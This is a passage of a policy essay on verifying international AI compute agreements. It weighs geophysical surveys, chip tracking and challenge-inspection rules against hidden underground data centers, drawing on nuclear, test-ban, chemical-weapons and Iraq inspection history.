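| Seismic and electrical lines | Approximate depth and shape | No | No |
| Vibration and magnetic sensors | Only by implication | Yes, while machines run | Weak hint |
| Power-line sensors, cooling equipment | No | Yes, and roughly how much power | Stronger hint |
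| Borehole with a camera | Yes | Perhaps, at one spot | Only if it reaches the right room |
| Entry | Yes | Yes | Yes, if inspectors may examine the equipment |

Purpose is the hardest of the three to establish from outside because no single instrument measures it, so inspectors have to combine several kinds of evidence. Suppose they have found an active cavern and put the odds that it is a data center at 1 to 4. They then learn that its load barely changes between day and night, that nearly all the power leaves as heat, and that no trucks carry products away. If these findings are 3, 5 and 5 times as likely for a data center as for other underground plants, the odds rise to 75 to 4, or 95 percent.

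That estimate is probably too high, because the clues overlap. A plant that turns all its power into heat usually has no products to ship, so the last finding may add little. Without it, the probability is 79 percent. A cryptocurrency mine would also match a data center on all three findings.

Analysts of North Korea often have this problem. *Underground Areas Identified at the Yongbyon Nuclear Facility* (2019), from 38North, a website that specializes in the country, describes two tunnel complexes that analysts identified from portals and rock heaps in satellite images. At least one power line seemed to run to an entrance, which suggested electrical equipment inside, but the analysts thought it "impossible to remotely discern their purposes." 38 North's *More Underground Facilities Near Yongbyon* (2020) describes another underground site nearby. Its purpose is also unknown and could be innocent,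 such as storage or civil defense.

A site visit may be inconclusive if the host restricts what inspectors can do. In September 1992, North Korea let the IAEA visit an explosives test site at Yongbyon but refused to let it take environmental samples. North Korea said the site was for shaping metal with explosives, and the agency could not prove otherwise (Albright and Faragasso, *North Korean Probable High Explosive Test Sites*, 2026). Similarly, a host could let inspectors see the racks in a data center but not check which chips they contain.

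### With access and without it

Happer and colleagues distinguished standoff sensors, which work from more than a kilometer away, from emplaced sensors, which must be placed near the facility. They judged standoff methods feasible but mostly difficult, and emplaced ones potentially more useful. They thought most techniques, being short-range, were unlikely to help characterize sites in countries that restrict overflights and visits. Surveying a site in those countries therefore depends on whether someone can place the sensors secretly.

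From a distance, a laser can measure the vibrations of an air vent, a transformer or an exposed water pipe much more easily than those of bare ground. Happer and colleagues also liked the idea of remotely detecting chemicals that fluoresce in sunlight. This might identify a weapons plant by its residues, but it would help little with a data center, which has no comparable residues.

One proposal for placing sensors secretly was to drop spike-mounted geophones from an aircraft at night, possibly without parachutes. Analysts would need to know each geophone's position to within about half a wavelength, or 25 meters for a 100-hertz hum in solid rock. One solution was to attach small radar reflectors, hidden in fake rocks for example, that a passing radar could locate. Each sensor could also send the radar tens to hundreds of bits per second by varying its reflector's response. Raw recordings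 of the hum would need around 3,000 bits per second, so the sensors would have to analyze the signal themselves and send only summaries.

Without access, inspectors could probably learn more about whether a site is in use than about the cavity itself. Running machines give off heat and vibration, but mapping the void generally requires a crew to carry instruments over the hill or set off charges. Happer and colleagues mentioned dropping small bombs as a seismic source in an emergency, though this would reveal the operation.

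### The visits to Kumchang-ri

In 1999, the United States ran this kind of test on an underground site in North Korea by entering it rather than using geophysics. *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, a profile by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, traces the suspicion to satellite photographs from 1989 that showed tunnels and pipelines under construction at Kumchang-ri. The suspicion grew when analysts determined that the military crew that had built the Yongbyon nuclear center was also working there. Some thought the site was big enough for a reactor, with nearby dams and pipelines to cool it. *Kumchangni*, a page by the Federation of American Scientists, gives the site's volume as 400,000 cubic meters, four times that of the reference hall.

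The suspicion became public in August 1998, when the New York Times reported that thousands of workers were digging into a mountain 25 miles northeast of Yongbyon (quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *North Korea's Underground Construction*). Kumchang-ri is actually northwest of Yongbyon. The Pentagon denied that the story was accurate, but by November American diplomats were negotiating for access.

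North Korea at first said the site was for storing food and asked for $300 million to let Americans see it. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection*, the United States refused to pay but agreed to a project to improve potato production. It also continued to send food aid, which it insisted was purely humanitarian. NTI reports that North Korea received 600,000 tons of food, worth about $300 million, after the inspection. The *U.S.-DPRK Joint Press Statement* (1999), issued after four rounds of talks, promised "satisfactory access," with a first visit in May and more to follow.

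Fourteen Americans visited the site from May 20 to 22, 1999. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reprints the State Department's account. After an orientation tour, the team spent two days measuring and filming all the underground areas of the main complex. Almost all the tunnels were bare rock, and the team saw no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment or tried to conceal part of the site.

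The department concluded that Kumchang-ri contained no plutonium reactor or reprocessing plant, finished or under construction, and that its layout suited neither. But according to FAS, the department also said the site could support such a facility in the future "with substantial modifications." A second team visited in May 2000 and found the complex still unfinished and empty, according to the U.S. State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000). That October, the US government announced that its concerns about the site had been resolved, according to the department's *Background Notes* (2000).

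Skeptics asked whether North Korea had moved equipment out before the first visit. Nine months had passed since the newspaper story, and a critic quoted by CBS News (1999) said the North had had almost a year to "clean out" the site. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang* reports that skeptics argued satellites had shown more vehicles and people there before the inspection. The State Department's spokesman replied that construction had not reached the stage where anyone would expect relevant equipment.

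The bare rock supports his answer. Removing a reactor's foundations, pipes and cables without leaving marks would be very difficult. A data center would be easier to empty. At eight chips per server, 100,000 chips fill 12,500 servers. If each server weighs 130 kilograms, 20-tonne trucks could take them all away in about 80 loads. Inspectors arriving nine months later would have to rely on the substation, the cooling pipes and the marks on the floor.

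### What a clean survey is worth

Suppose inspectors think there is a 50 percent chance that a site contains the reference hall, and their survey has the same 95 percent detection rate and 1 percent false alarm rate as the instrument in the earlier examples. A clean result therefore has a 5 percent chance if the hall is there and a 99 percent chance if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hall after a clean survey is

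(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 4.8%

The probability falls by a factor of ten, which is usually a good reason to move on to another site. But the 95 percent detection rate applies only at a particular depth. The table shows how quickly the gravity survey's detection rate could fall if the hall were deeper. The calculation is for a single reading directly above the hall and assumes that natural variation in the rock scatters such readings by about 29 microgal, which gives 95 percent detection at 100 meters.

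| Depth of hall | Gravity anomaly | Chance of detection | Probability of a hall after a clean survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 m | 116 microgal | 95% | 5% |
| 150 m | 64 microgal | 44% | 36% |
| 200 m | 39 microgal | 16% | 46% |
| 300 m | 19 microgal | 5% | 49% |

If the hall might be 200 meters down, inspectors learn almost nothing from a gravity survey that shows no anomaly. Inspectors who find nothing should therefore report the size and depth of hall they could have detected. Combining measurements from many stations would somewhat improve the chance of detection.

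A clean result from passive listening has a different weakness, because the operator can switch the machines off. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, idling the hall for two weeks would cost about $67 million, less than 3 percent of the price of the chips. A state that had bothered to hide the hall would surely pay that.

A clean survey is also no reason to think that the next valley is empty, and it may even make a hall there more likely. Suppose inspectors are certain that the country has exactly one hall. Before the survey, they give the suspected site a 50 percent chance of holding it and each of 50 other sites a 1 percent chance. A clean survey raises the chance for each of the other sites to 1.9 percent.

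At Kumchang-ri, there may really have been a facility in the next valley. Several Asian officials told Albright and Faragasso's institute that North Korea had a nuclear-related explosives test site at Kumchang-ni (another spelling of the name), but did not say exactly where. Albright and Faragasso searched satellite images of the area and identified a probable site about a kilometer from the tunnels. The earliest image they cite is from 2010, so the site may not have existed when the Americans visited. Its purpose is disputed. Another group had earlier labeled it a missile launch site, while 38 North's *North Korean Underground Facility* (2017), apparently discussing the same compound, concluded that it probably had nothing to do with missiles.

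The Americans had inspected only one complex. The North Korea Advisory Group's *Report to The Speaker, U.S. House of Representatives* (1999) cites an estimate of 8,000 underground structures in North Korea. At three days each, one team would need about 66 years to visit them all, not counting time spent negotiating access.

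## How earlier treaties separated search from inspection of a site

American diplomats needed four rounds of talks to get a team into Kumchang-ri because no agreement gave the United States the right to inspect a site inside a North Korean mountain. Several arms control treaties specify in advance who can request an inspection, how much ground it can cover and what inspectors can bring. They treat searching a territory separately from examining a suspected site, and grant much broader rights to do the second.

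### Nuclear safeguards: one location or a wide area

Until 1991, IAEA inspectors mainly checked nuclear material that states had declared. The agency had neither the political backing nor the resources to look for covert plants, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress. After the Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a large secret program in Iraq, and the agency's members agreed to give it more power. The result was the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which a state can adopt on top of its ordinary safeguards agreement.

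The protocol relies heavily on environmental sampling. Nuclear plants leave traces of radioactive material in dust, soil, water and air, and laboratories can identify extremely small amounts. Article 18 defines two types of sampling. Location-specific sampling collects samples at a location the agency names, or in its immediate vicinity, to help determine whether that location has undeclared nuclear material or activities. Wide-area sampling collects the same kinds of samples at a set of locations to help determine this for a wide area.

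The two definitions are worded almost identically, but they carry very different rights. Under Article 5.c, a state must let inspectors take location-specific samples anywhere the agency names. If it can't, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors at adjacent places or by other means. The agency usually gives 24 hours' notice. If the samples don't resolve the question, inspectors may then make visual observations and measure radiation at the same location under Article 6.d.

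Article 9 covers wide-area sampling. The agency can't request access for it until its Board of Governors has approved the method and procedures and the agency has consulted the state. As far as the public record shows, the Board has never given that approval.

One reason is that the method was less mature when the protocol was drafted. *Wide-area monitoring to detect undeclared nuclear facilities* describes the agency's field trials of 1993 and 1994, which tested short-range monitoring by inspectors already visiting a site. The other reason is cost. Analysts have assessed wide-area sampling many times since, and *A Concept for the Affordable and Rapid Deployment of a WAES Capability* reports that most assessments found it very costly. *The Case for the Application of Worldwide Marine Radioactivity Studies* calls it both the most effective deterrent to undeclared facilities and "currently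 cost-prohibitive." *Screening of Potential Sites for Undeclared Nuclear Facilities in Environmental Monitoring*, from a US national laboratory, warns of "exorbitant costs" because a large area may need many sampling sites.

A rough calculation suggests that a hidden reprocessing plant would be hard to detect from 100 kilometers away by the krypton-85 it releases, a radioactive gas that is hard to trap. Separating 8 kilograms of plutonium from spent fuel, which the IAEA considers about enough for a first bomb, releases about 100 trillion becquerels of the gas, or 3 million becquerels a second if spread over a year. If the plume at that distance is 20 kilometers wide and 1 kilometer high, in a wind of 5 meters per second, the plant adds 0.03 becquerels to each cubic meter of air. Ordinary air already contains about 1.5, mostly from declared plants, and that background often varies by more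 than the 2 percent the hidden plant would add. A plant that released its gas in short bursts would be easier to detect, since releasing a week's gas in one day would add 14 percent.

Even so, wind lets this method detect a facility from farther away than any gravity meter can. Covering the reference country with stations 100 kilometers apart would take 960 stations, compared with 960 million in the gravity survey. But a plume 20 kilometers wide would often pass between them, and closing the gaps would take about 25 times as many stations.

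The IAEA has done something close to wide-area sampling once, in Iraq in the 1990s, under the authority of the UN Security Council. Iraq had just lost a war and was in no position to refuse. Inspectors sampled the country's main rivers and lakes, which required far fewer stations than an air network because a river collects traces from its whole basin. The analysis was sensitive enough to detect isotopes from permitted medical use.

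### The test ban: a global network and a small inspection area

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 assigns the search to a permanent network. Article IV provides for seismic, underwater sound, infrasound and radionuclide stations around the world, with 337 facilities planned, including laboratories. A worldwide search is possible because even a small nuclear explosion sends low-frequency waves thousands of kilometers through the Earth. The network recorded all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017. But a seismic record may not be enough to tell a nuclear explosion from a large chemical one. When Namibia agreed to host an inspection exercise, the treaty's organization explained that "the final confirmation must still come from what is found on the ground" (CTBTO, 2025).

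Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a member state that wants an on-site inspection must request one and name the place. The request must rest on data from the treaty's monitoring network, on technical information from the state's own satellites and sensors, or on both (CTBTO, 2023). A defector's account alone would not be enough. The request must give the event's estimated coordinates, with a margin of error, and the boundaries of the area to inspect. That area must be continuous, no larger than 1,000 square kilometers and no more than 50 kilometers across in any direction.

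The limit matches the accuracy with which the network's designers hoped to locate an explosion. It is also about one ten-thousandth of the reference country's area, so the network rules out nearly all of the country before inspectors travel there.

An Executive Council of 51 states controls what happens next. Days in this table run from its approval of the request.

| Step | Rule | Source in the treaty |
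| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision on the request | Within 96 hours, with at least 30 votes in favor | Article IV, 46 |
| Arrival in the country | Within 6 days of the request | Article IV, 53 |
| First stage, up to day 25 | Observation and photography, radiation measurements, samples, listening for aftershocks | Protocol, Part II, 69–70 |
| Progress report, by day 25 | Work continues unless 26 members vote within 72 hours to stop it | Article IV, 47 |
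| Second stage, to day 60 | Adds active seismic surveys, magnetic and gravity mapping, ground radar and electrical measurements | Protocol, Part II, 69–70 |
| Drilling | 26 votes in favor | Article IV, 48 |
| Extension of up to 70 days | 26 votes in favor | Article IV, 49 |

A member that abstains makes it harder to start an inspection and, after the progress report, harder to stop one. The main political fight is therefore likely to come in the first 96 hours, when the only evidence is what the network and national satellites have recorded.

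Most geophysical methods have to wait for the second stage, but inspectors can listen for aftershocks in the first because these die away. Except during drilling, the team can have no more than 40 members in the country. If 20 of them formed ten gravity crews that each measured 100 stations a day, surveying the full 1,000 square kilometers on a 100-meter grid would take 100 days. The second stage lasts about 35 days, or 105 with the longest possible extension. Inspectors therefore need to narrow the area a great deal in the first 25 days if they want to use such methods.

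Aircraft are of limited help. The team has a right to 12 hours of flying over the area with binoculars, cameras and location-finding equipment. It needs the host's agreement for further flights or for airborne instruments such as magnetometers.

The host can also restrict access to sites of up to 4 square kilometers each and 50 square kilometers in total, or 5 percent of the largest permitted inspection area. A single site could be as large as the suspected valley in the earlier survey example. Inspectors can work up to the boundary of such a site, but if the reference hall were in the middle, a gravity meter at the boundary would be a kilometer away horizontally and would register a signal of about 0.2 microgal. If the inspectors show that they can't do the necessary work from outside, some of them can enter on terms they negotiate with the host.

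### What the field exercises showed

No real inspection has taken place, because the treaty is not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states. Eight of them, including the United States and China, had not ratified by 2014, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The CTBTO has instead run large exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008, Jordan in 2014 and Namibia in 2026.

The Jordan exercise is the best publicly documented example of how a team narrows its search inside the permitted area. According to CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully* (2014), the team began with nearly 1,000 square kilometers near the Dead Sea. It studied satellite images and archives, flew over the area, set out seismic sensors, and looked for visible signs and radiation on the ground. This reduced the area to a little over 20 patches for closer examination. At one of them,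 the team found radionuclides that pointed to a nuclear explosion. It then used geophysical methods there and found signs consistent with a recent underground test.

The team identified the place from radionuclides, and geophysics supplied supporting evidence. The exercise lasted five weeks and used 150 tonnes of equipment. Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, concluded that it was "absolutely hopeless" to try to hide a nuclear explosion. The exercise could not show this, because the organizers had devised the case and given the team something to find. A real team might spend 60 days examining the site of an earthquake, and nobody could be sure afterward whether the team had missed anything.

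Inspectors in Namibia had about 900 square kilometers to search for planted sites, Hartman (2026) reported in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) put the number of experts at about 250 and the dates at October 10 to November 20.

### Three inspections a year or seven

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty sets no annual quota of inspections, though a state never has to accept two at once. Disagreement over a quota helped prevent a full test ban in 1963. Seismologists could then record many underground explosions but could not distinguish the smaller ones from earthquakes, so Western governments wanted to inspect the sites of some unexplained events in the Soviet Union each year.

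The two sides haggled for years over the number of inspections. According to a chronology in TIME, the Soviet Union offered three a year in August 1960, and the United States had suggested 20. TIME reported during the talks that a later Western proposal asked for at least 12 inspections a year and 19 permanent control posts on Soviet soil. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer, objecting that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies."

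Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev reopened the question of inspections after the Cuban missile crisis. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* dates his letter to President Kennedy to December 19, 1962. In it he accepted inspections in principle but would allow only two or three. He wrote that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said two to four would be enough. Kennedy replied that Dean had said eight to ten. In February 1963 the United States lowered its demand to seven, and the Soviet Union refused.

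To see how much the difference mattered, suppose a state hides one test among a year's unexplained events, and inspectors choose at random which events to visit.

| Unexplained events in a year | Chance of visiting the test site with 3 inspections | With 7 | With 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 7% | 20% |
| 50 | 6% | 14% | 40% |
| 20 | 15% | 35% | 100% |

Inspectors would do better than this if they could pick out the most suspicious events, and worse if they visited the right place and found nothing. But the odds also depended heavily on the seismographs, since reducing the unexplained events in the table from 49 to 21 improves the odds exactly as much as raising the quota from three to seven. The American demand was not arbitrary, because it fell as seismology improved.

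Science still couldn't determine what risk of exposure was high enough, because 6 percent might deter a cautious government while a reckless one might ignore 35 percent. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records disagreement even within the Kennedy administration over how many inspections were necessary. In March 1963 an opinion article in The Harvard Crimson argued that by asking for only seven, Washington had tacitly admitted that a treaty needed very few. I think the numbers instead reflected how much doubt one government would accept and how many foreign inspectors the other would admit.

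The negotiators never agreed on how many inspections to allow. Instead, they left underground tests out of the treaty, which removed the need for inspections, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The three governments signed it on August 5, 1963, and continued testing underground for decades.

### Chemical weapons: a perimeter on a map

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has no global monitoring network to show inspectors where to look. Inspectors routinely visit declared plants. Anywhere else, a member state has to find the suspicious site itself and then demand a challenge inspection under Article IX. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it.

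Under Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, which FAS reproduces, a state requesting a challenge inspection has to describe a particular site, including its size and type, and state its concern about possible non-compliance. It also has to draw a perimeter on a map, with coordinates given to the nearest second, or about 30 meters on the ground. The perimeter has to run at least 10 meters outside any building and can't cut through an existing security fence.

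The inspected state can propose a different perimeter, which should enclose all of the first. If the two sides can't agree, the inspected state's version becomes final. A larger perimeter can work against the inspectors. Before they get inside, they can take samples only at the perimeter and in a band up to 50 meters wide outside it, so moving it outward keeps them farther from the suspected building.

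The host must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, whereas North Korea had nine months before the inspection at Kumchang-ri. The inspectors then have 84 hours unless the host agrees to more. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the host must start recording vehicles that leave the site, to make it harder to empty before the inspectors enter.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention in the treaty's first five years but didn't request one. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) considered the case for using the procedure after the 2018 attack on Douma, which killed about 43 people, and called it "uncharted territory." The Arms Control Association (2021) was still urging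 states to set a precedent.

The most likely reason the procedure has gone unused is that the accuser has a lot to lose. Suppose a government is 70 percent sure that a site makes chemical weapons, and that an inspection would find proof in 60 percent of cases where it does. The chance of finding proof is then only 42 percent. In the other 58 percent of cases, the accused state can claim vindication, even though it may well be guilty. The accuser may also have exposed an intelligence source, and it has invited a retaliatory request against one of its own plants. Private consultations carry fewer of these risks. The threat of an inspection may still have deterred some cheating, but there is no evidence either way because the procedure has not been used.

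### The radar search for Iraq's missiles

UN inspectors in Iraq had much wider powers than any of these treaties grant. After the 1991 war, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its longer-range missiles and created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to make sure it did. Iraq handed over 48 operational missiles for destruction. In March 1992, according to FAS, it disclosed that it had concealed most of its operational missile force from the commission, and said it had since secretly destroyed those missiles. Inspectors had good reason to suspect that some were still buried in the desert.

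In the fall of 1993, UNSCOM searched Iraq for banned weapons using ground-penetrating radar on specially adapted helicopters. It called the mission its largest and most complex to date. Eighty-five inspectors from nine countries spent a month visiting more than 30 sites in the center, north and west of the country and found none.

Although the inspectors had helicopters and few restrictions, they surveyed only selected sites. If the sites had averaged 10 square kilometers, 30 of them would have covered less than 0.1 percent of Iraq. The survey could therefore provide only weak evidence about whether Iraq was hiding missiles. Suppose inspectors had thought there was a 50 percent chance that Iraq was hiding missiles, a 40 percent chance that any hidden missiles were at the listed sites, and an 80 percent chance that the radar would detect them there. Finding nothing would have lowered the probability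 of hidden missiles from 50 to about 40 percent.

Later discoveries came from people, documents and intercepted shipments. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programs, defected to Jordan, and Iraq soon led inspectors to crates of documents on a chicken farm. That November, Jordan seized nearly 240 missile gyroscopes on their way to Iraq. UNSCOM learned of more than 200 other guidance parts, taken from dismantled Russian submarine missiles, only after it confronted Iraqi officials with the evidence.

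UNSCOM made most of its progress on the missing missiles by matching debris to individual missiles, for example by the numbers on engine components. Its inspectors eventually accounted for all but two of the 819 Scuds that the Soviet Union had supplied. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team, recovered Iraqi documents that listed the serial numbers of all 819 and that Iraq had reportedly never shown to the UN. The group found no evidence that Iraq had kept any Scuds after 1991, so there were probably none for the radar crews to find.

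## What this means for agreements on AI

UN inspectors resolved most of the doubt about Iraq's missiles by accounting for them one by one, and people who design agreements on AI mostly hope to do the same with chips. Some chips will still be missing from the count, and a state could have put them in an undeclared building. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), secret data centers are the hardest problem for such an agreement, and whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the best ways to find them.

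### What the proposals include

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and recorded which methods of finding hidden facilities each one includes.

| Method | Proposals that include it |
| --- | --- |
| Satellite images | 6 of 8 |
| Aerial images | 5 |
| Power monitoring | 5 |
| Whistleblower protection | 5 |
| Human intelligence and interviews | 4 |
| Cyber and signals intelligence | 2 |
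| Monitoring where researchers work | 2 |
| Geophysical sensing | 1 |

Two of the eight, by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre, include none of these methods. Only Scher and Thiergart's includes geophysical sensing, which they list as a way to make secret underground construction less likely. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would help most with underground sites, which satellites can't see inside, but warn that an operator could damp the vibrations. That is a fair objection to listening, but damping wouldn't affect a gravity survey, which detects the missing rock.

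Scher and Thiergart don't want an agreement to depend on finding buildings. They expect a state could hide clusters of 5,000 chips, and think that looking for data centers might work if only sites with more than about 50,000 chips mattered. The reference hall holds twice that many, so it is in the range where they think a search might work.

They also doubt Wasil and colleagues' (2024) suggestion that power use could reveal secret sites, because a training run split between many sites would need little power at each. Wasil and colleagues also propose satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Harack and colleagues (2025) include all of these methods and add human intelligence and interviews. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as ready to use now. The main drawbacks of inspection are that it takes a lot of labor and can't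 provide continuous monitoring.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and inspections of suspect sites as supplements. They reason that both would work poorly against a well-hidden site or training spread over many small ones. Their main defenses against hidden sites are whistleblowers, interviews, national intelligence, and checks on who has held each chip since it left the factory. They also point out that hiding a site makes these methods more effective, because building underground costs more and involves more people, any of whom might talk.

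The most detailed rules are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary. It rates how useful each method is to other countries for finding clusters of different sizes. Satellite images and power monitoring are very useful for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. At 1,000, satellite images are only somewhat useful and power monitoring is no longer listed. Inspections remain very useful down to 100, and whistleblowers down to 16. Geophysical sensing isn't listed, but in the commentary, inspections are used for site confirmation, following up suspicions that other methods raise.

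In their draft, Scher and colleagues say that finding data centers with 100,000 chips is easy, while Koopmanschap and Barten think that concealed sites of up to that size can't be ruled out. They disagree less than it seems, because Scher and colleagues are mainly optimistic about finding existing data centers, many of which are public knowledge, and think that large secret state-run sites probably don't exist yet. A data center that a state built after deciding to cheat would be harder to find.

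### How the threshold sets the smallest site

Four of the eight proposals limit the amount of computation in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of arithmetic. The other four leave the limit open. The limit determines how small a hidden site can be and still matter. If a run may last a time T, the number of chips needed to reach a limit of C operations is

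N = C/(R × T)

where R is the useful speed of one chip. Scher and colleagues' figures imply about 10¹⁵ operations per second for an H100, which assumes low-precision arithmetic at half the chip's top speed. The table applies this to the limits that Koopmanschap and Barten collected, for a run of 100 days.

| Proposal | Training runs banned above | H100s needed in 100 days | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
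| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 116 | 0.15 MW |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,160 | 1.5 MW |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 116,000 | 150 MW |

Only the last row describes a site near the size of the reference hall. The sites in the first two rows are well below 10 megawatts, the smallest size at which Clymer's classifier recognized data centers in satellite images. A state willing to wait could also use fewer chips for longer, and 32,000 H100s could reach even 10²⁷ operations in a year.

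Some proposals also limit the speed of a cluster. At the H100's rated speed of 989 trillion operations per second, Aguirre's ban on clusters faster than 10²⁰ operations per second begins at about 100,000 chips, almost exactly the number in the reference hall. But his licensing requirement begins at about 1,000 chips, and Miotti and colleagues' at about 100. The draft agreement requires states to declare any cluster of more than 16 chips. A 16-chip cluster would draw about 21 kilowatts, and Scher and colleagues admit that this limit is hard to enforce. They chose it partly because 16 chips would need two years to reach the banned amount of training, so inspectors can tolerate missing one such cluster but not hundreds working together.

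The dangerous size also shrinks over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate, which the draft also cites, that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a task that takes 100,000 H100s today would take about 11,000 two years from now. If chips' computing per watt also improves by a factor of 1.6 per year, the power needed would fall from 130 megawatts to less than 6 over the same period.

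Smaller sites are harder to find and to confirm. If the hall shrank in proportion to the number of H100-equivalents, its volume would be about 11,000 cubic meters. The gravity anomaly 100 meters above it would be around 20 microgal, less than the natural scatter of 29 microgal assumed earlier for a suspected site. A crew could still drill or listen for machinery, but the gravity survey would lose most of its value. The draft agreement bans research on better training algorithms and more efficient chips partly to keep sites from shrinking in this way.

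Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity is the first part of verification to fail as thresholds drop. The other two parts, keeping new chips under control and preventing misuse of monitored ones, concern chips inspectors already know about.

### Tracking chips instead of searching for buildings

If inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, a state could fill a hidden hall only with chips it already had. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore argue that, if chip tracking succeeded, inspectors would have to find hidden stock only once, when a state enters the agreement. Later searches would not have to account for new chips.

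The supply chain makes tracking chips plausible. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines for the most advanced chip printing. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 fabrication plants to watch, compared with tens of thousands of data centers. Another reason they prefer tracking chips is that most data centers don't do AI work, and some run classified government networks that no state wants to show to inspectors. As a last resort, an agreement could halt production at any plant that inspectors can't monitor.

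Tracking would have to be very accurate, though. If manufacturers make 10 million H100-equivalents a year and 1 percent go untracked, that is enough to fill one reference hall each year.

It also does nothing about chips that are already missing, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that existing chips are a challenge for their scheme. Under the draft agreement, states have 120 days to declare their clusters. Authorities are expected to have the largest sites under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 chips by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. These targets are for a cooperative state with access to its own sales records. A state that wants to keep a hidden reserve will leave it out of the declaration.

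The search at entry may never be complete. The draft expects other countries to keep gathering intelligence on possible secret projects after the second year. It also notes that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the world's total becomes. If algorithms keep improving, the same hidden stock becomes more dangerous each year. Tracking chips puts an upper limit on that stock. If inspectors know that at most 150,000 H100-equivalents are missing, they can look for one reference hall or several smaller sites and rule out ten halls.

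This is a good reason to begin tracking chips before anyone agrees on limits. Every year without tracking adds to the number of chips inspectors will later have to find.

### Rules for cues and inspections

The draft agreement allows a challenge inspection "upon credible information about dangerous AI activities" but doesn't define "credible." The earlier calculations suggest a low standard. With the instrument used there, an alarm is right about half the time if the prior probability of a facility at the site is 1 percent, and 83 percent of the time if it is 5 percent. Information that raises the probability to about 5 percent is therefore enough to make a survey worthwhile. If negotiators read "credible" as "more likely than not," they would rule out nearly every useful inspection, including one based on a single defector of doubtful reliability.

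The lower standard is politically difficult because 19 of every 20 inspections would find nothing. Governments would have to explain to the public in advance that this is normal and that an inspection is not an accusation. For weaker cues, Baker and colleagues suggest graduated steps, beginning with a request for clarification, since a state might have a good explanation for a new power line to a disused mine. But the request would also warn a guilty operator, so inspectors may prefer to skip it when a site could be emptied quickly.

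**Who may submit a cue.** Any member of the draft agreement can request an inspection. The agreement's technical staff can in effect do so too, because the Executive Council may act on their analysis. Whistleblowers can report directly to the technical body. These rules are broader than those of the nuclear test ban, which requires sensor data, and they suit hidden halls better because insiders have often supplied the first lead. However, the Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so as written, either could veto an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it, would prevent this.

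**How to protect sources.** The draft provides whistleblowers with secure channels, protection from retaliation, and asylum for themselves and their families. It also requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China without filtering. These provisions conflict for an engineer at a secret Chinese or American site, because his report would go to the government he is reporting on. Even if his name were removed, the details could identify him. A better rule would let the technical body withhold a source's report from the state it concerns and disclose only the place to be inspected. Inspectors could also visit several plausible sites at once so that the host can't tell which visit followed a tip, though this would use more of the quota.

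The draft sets no limit on the size of the search area. The area should be large enough to allow for errors in the cue and for the distance between a visible portal and the hall it leads to. If the hall could be up to 2 kilometers from the portal in any direction, the area is 12.6 square kilometers. A 100-meter gravity grid would then need about 1,260 stations, or 13 crew-days at the optimistic rate of 100 stations a day. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per square kilometer, the chance of a false alarm would be about 12 percent. Both figures are manageable. At 1,000 square kilometers, the maximum under the test ban, a crew would expect ten false alarms, and the survey would take years unless many crews shared it.

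The draft does not list the instruments inspectors may use, presumably because it was written for inspectors who walk in and look for server racks. That works if the host shows them the right rooms. Inspectors need geophysical instruments when the host denies that a facility exists, or when they want to check that they have seen every room. A treaty should therefore name vibration sensors, magnetometers, gravity meters, and seismic and electrical equipment in advance, because a host that can object to each item on arrival can delay the work for weeks. Passive listening should come first, and drilling should need separate approval. Baker and colleagues describe a related practice in nuclear safeguards, where inspectors check a plant's design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms. A gravity survey could similarly check for hidden rooms around a declared underground data center.

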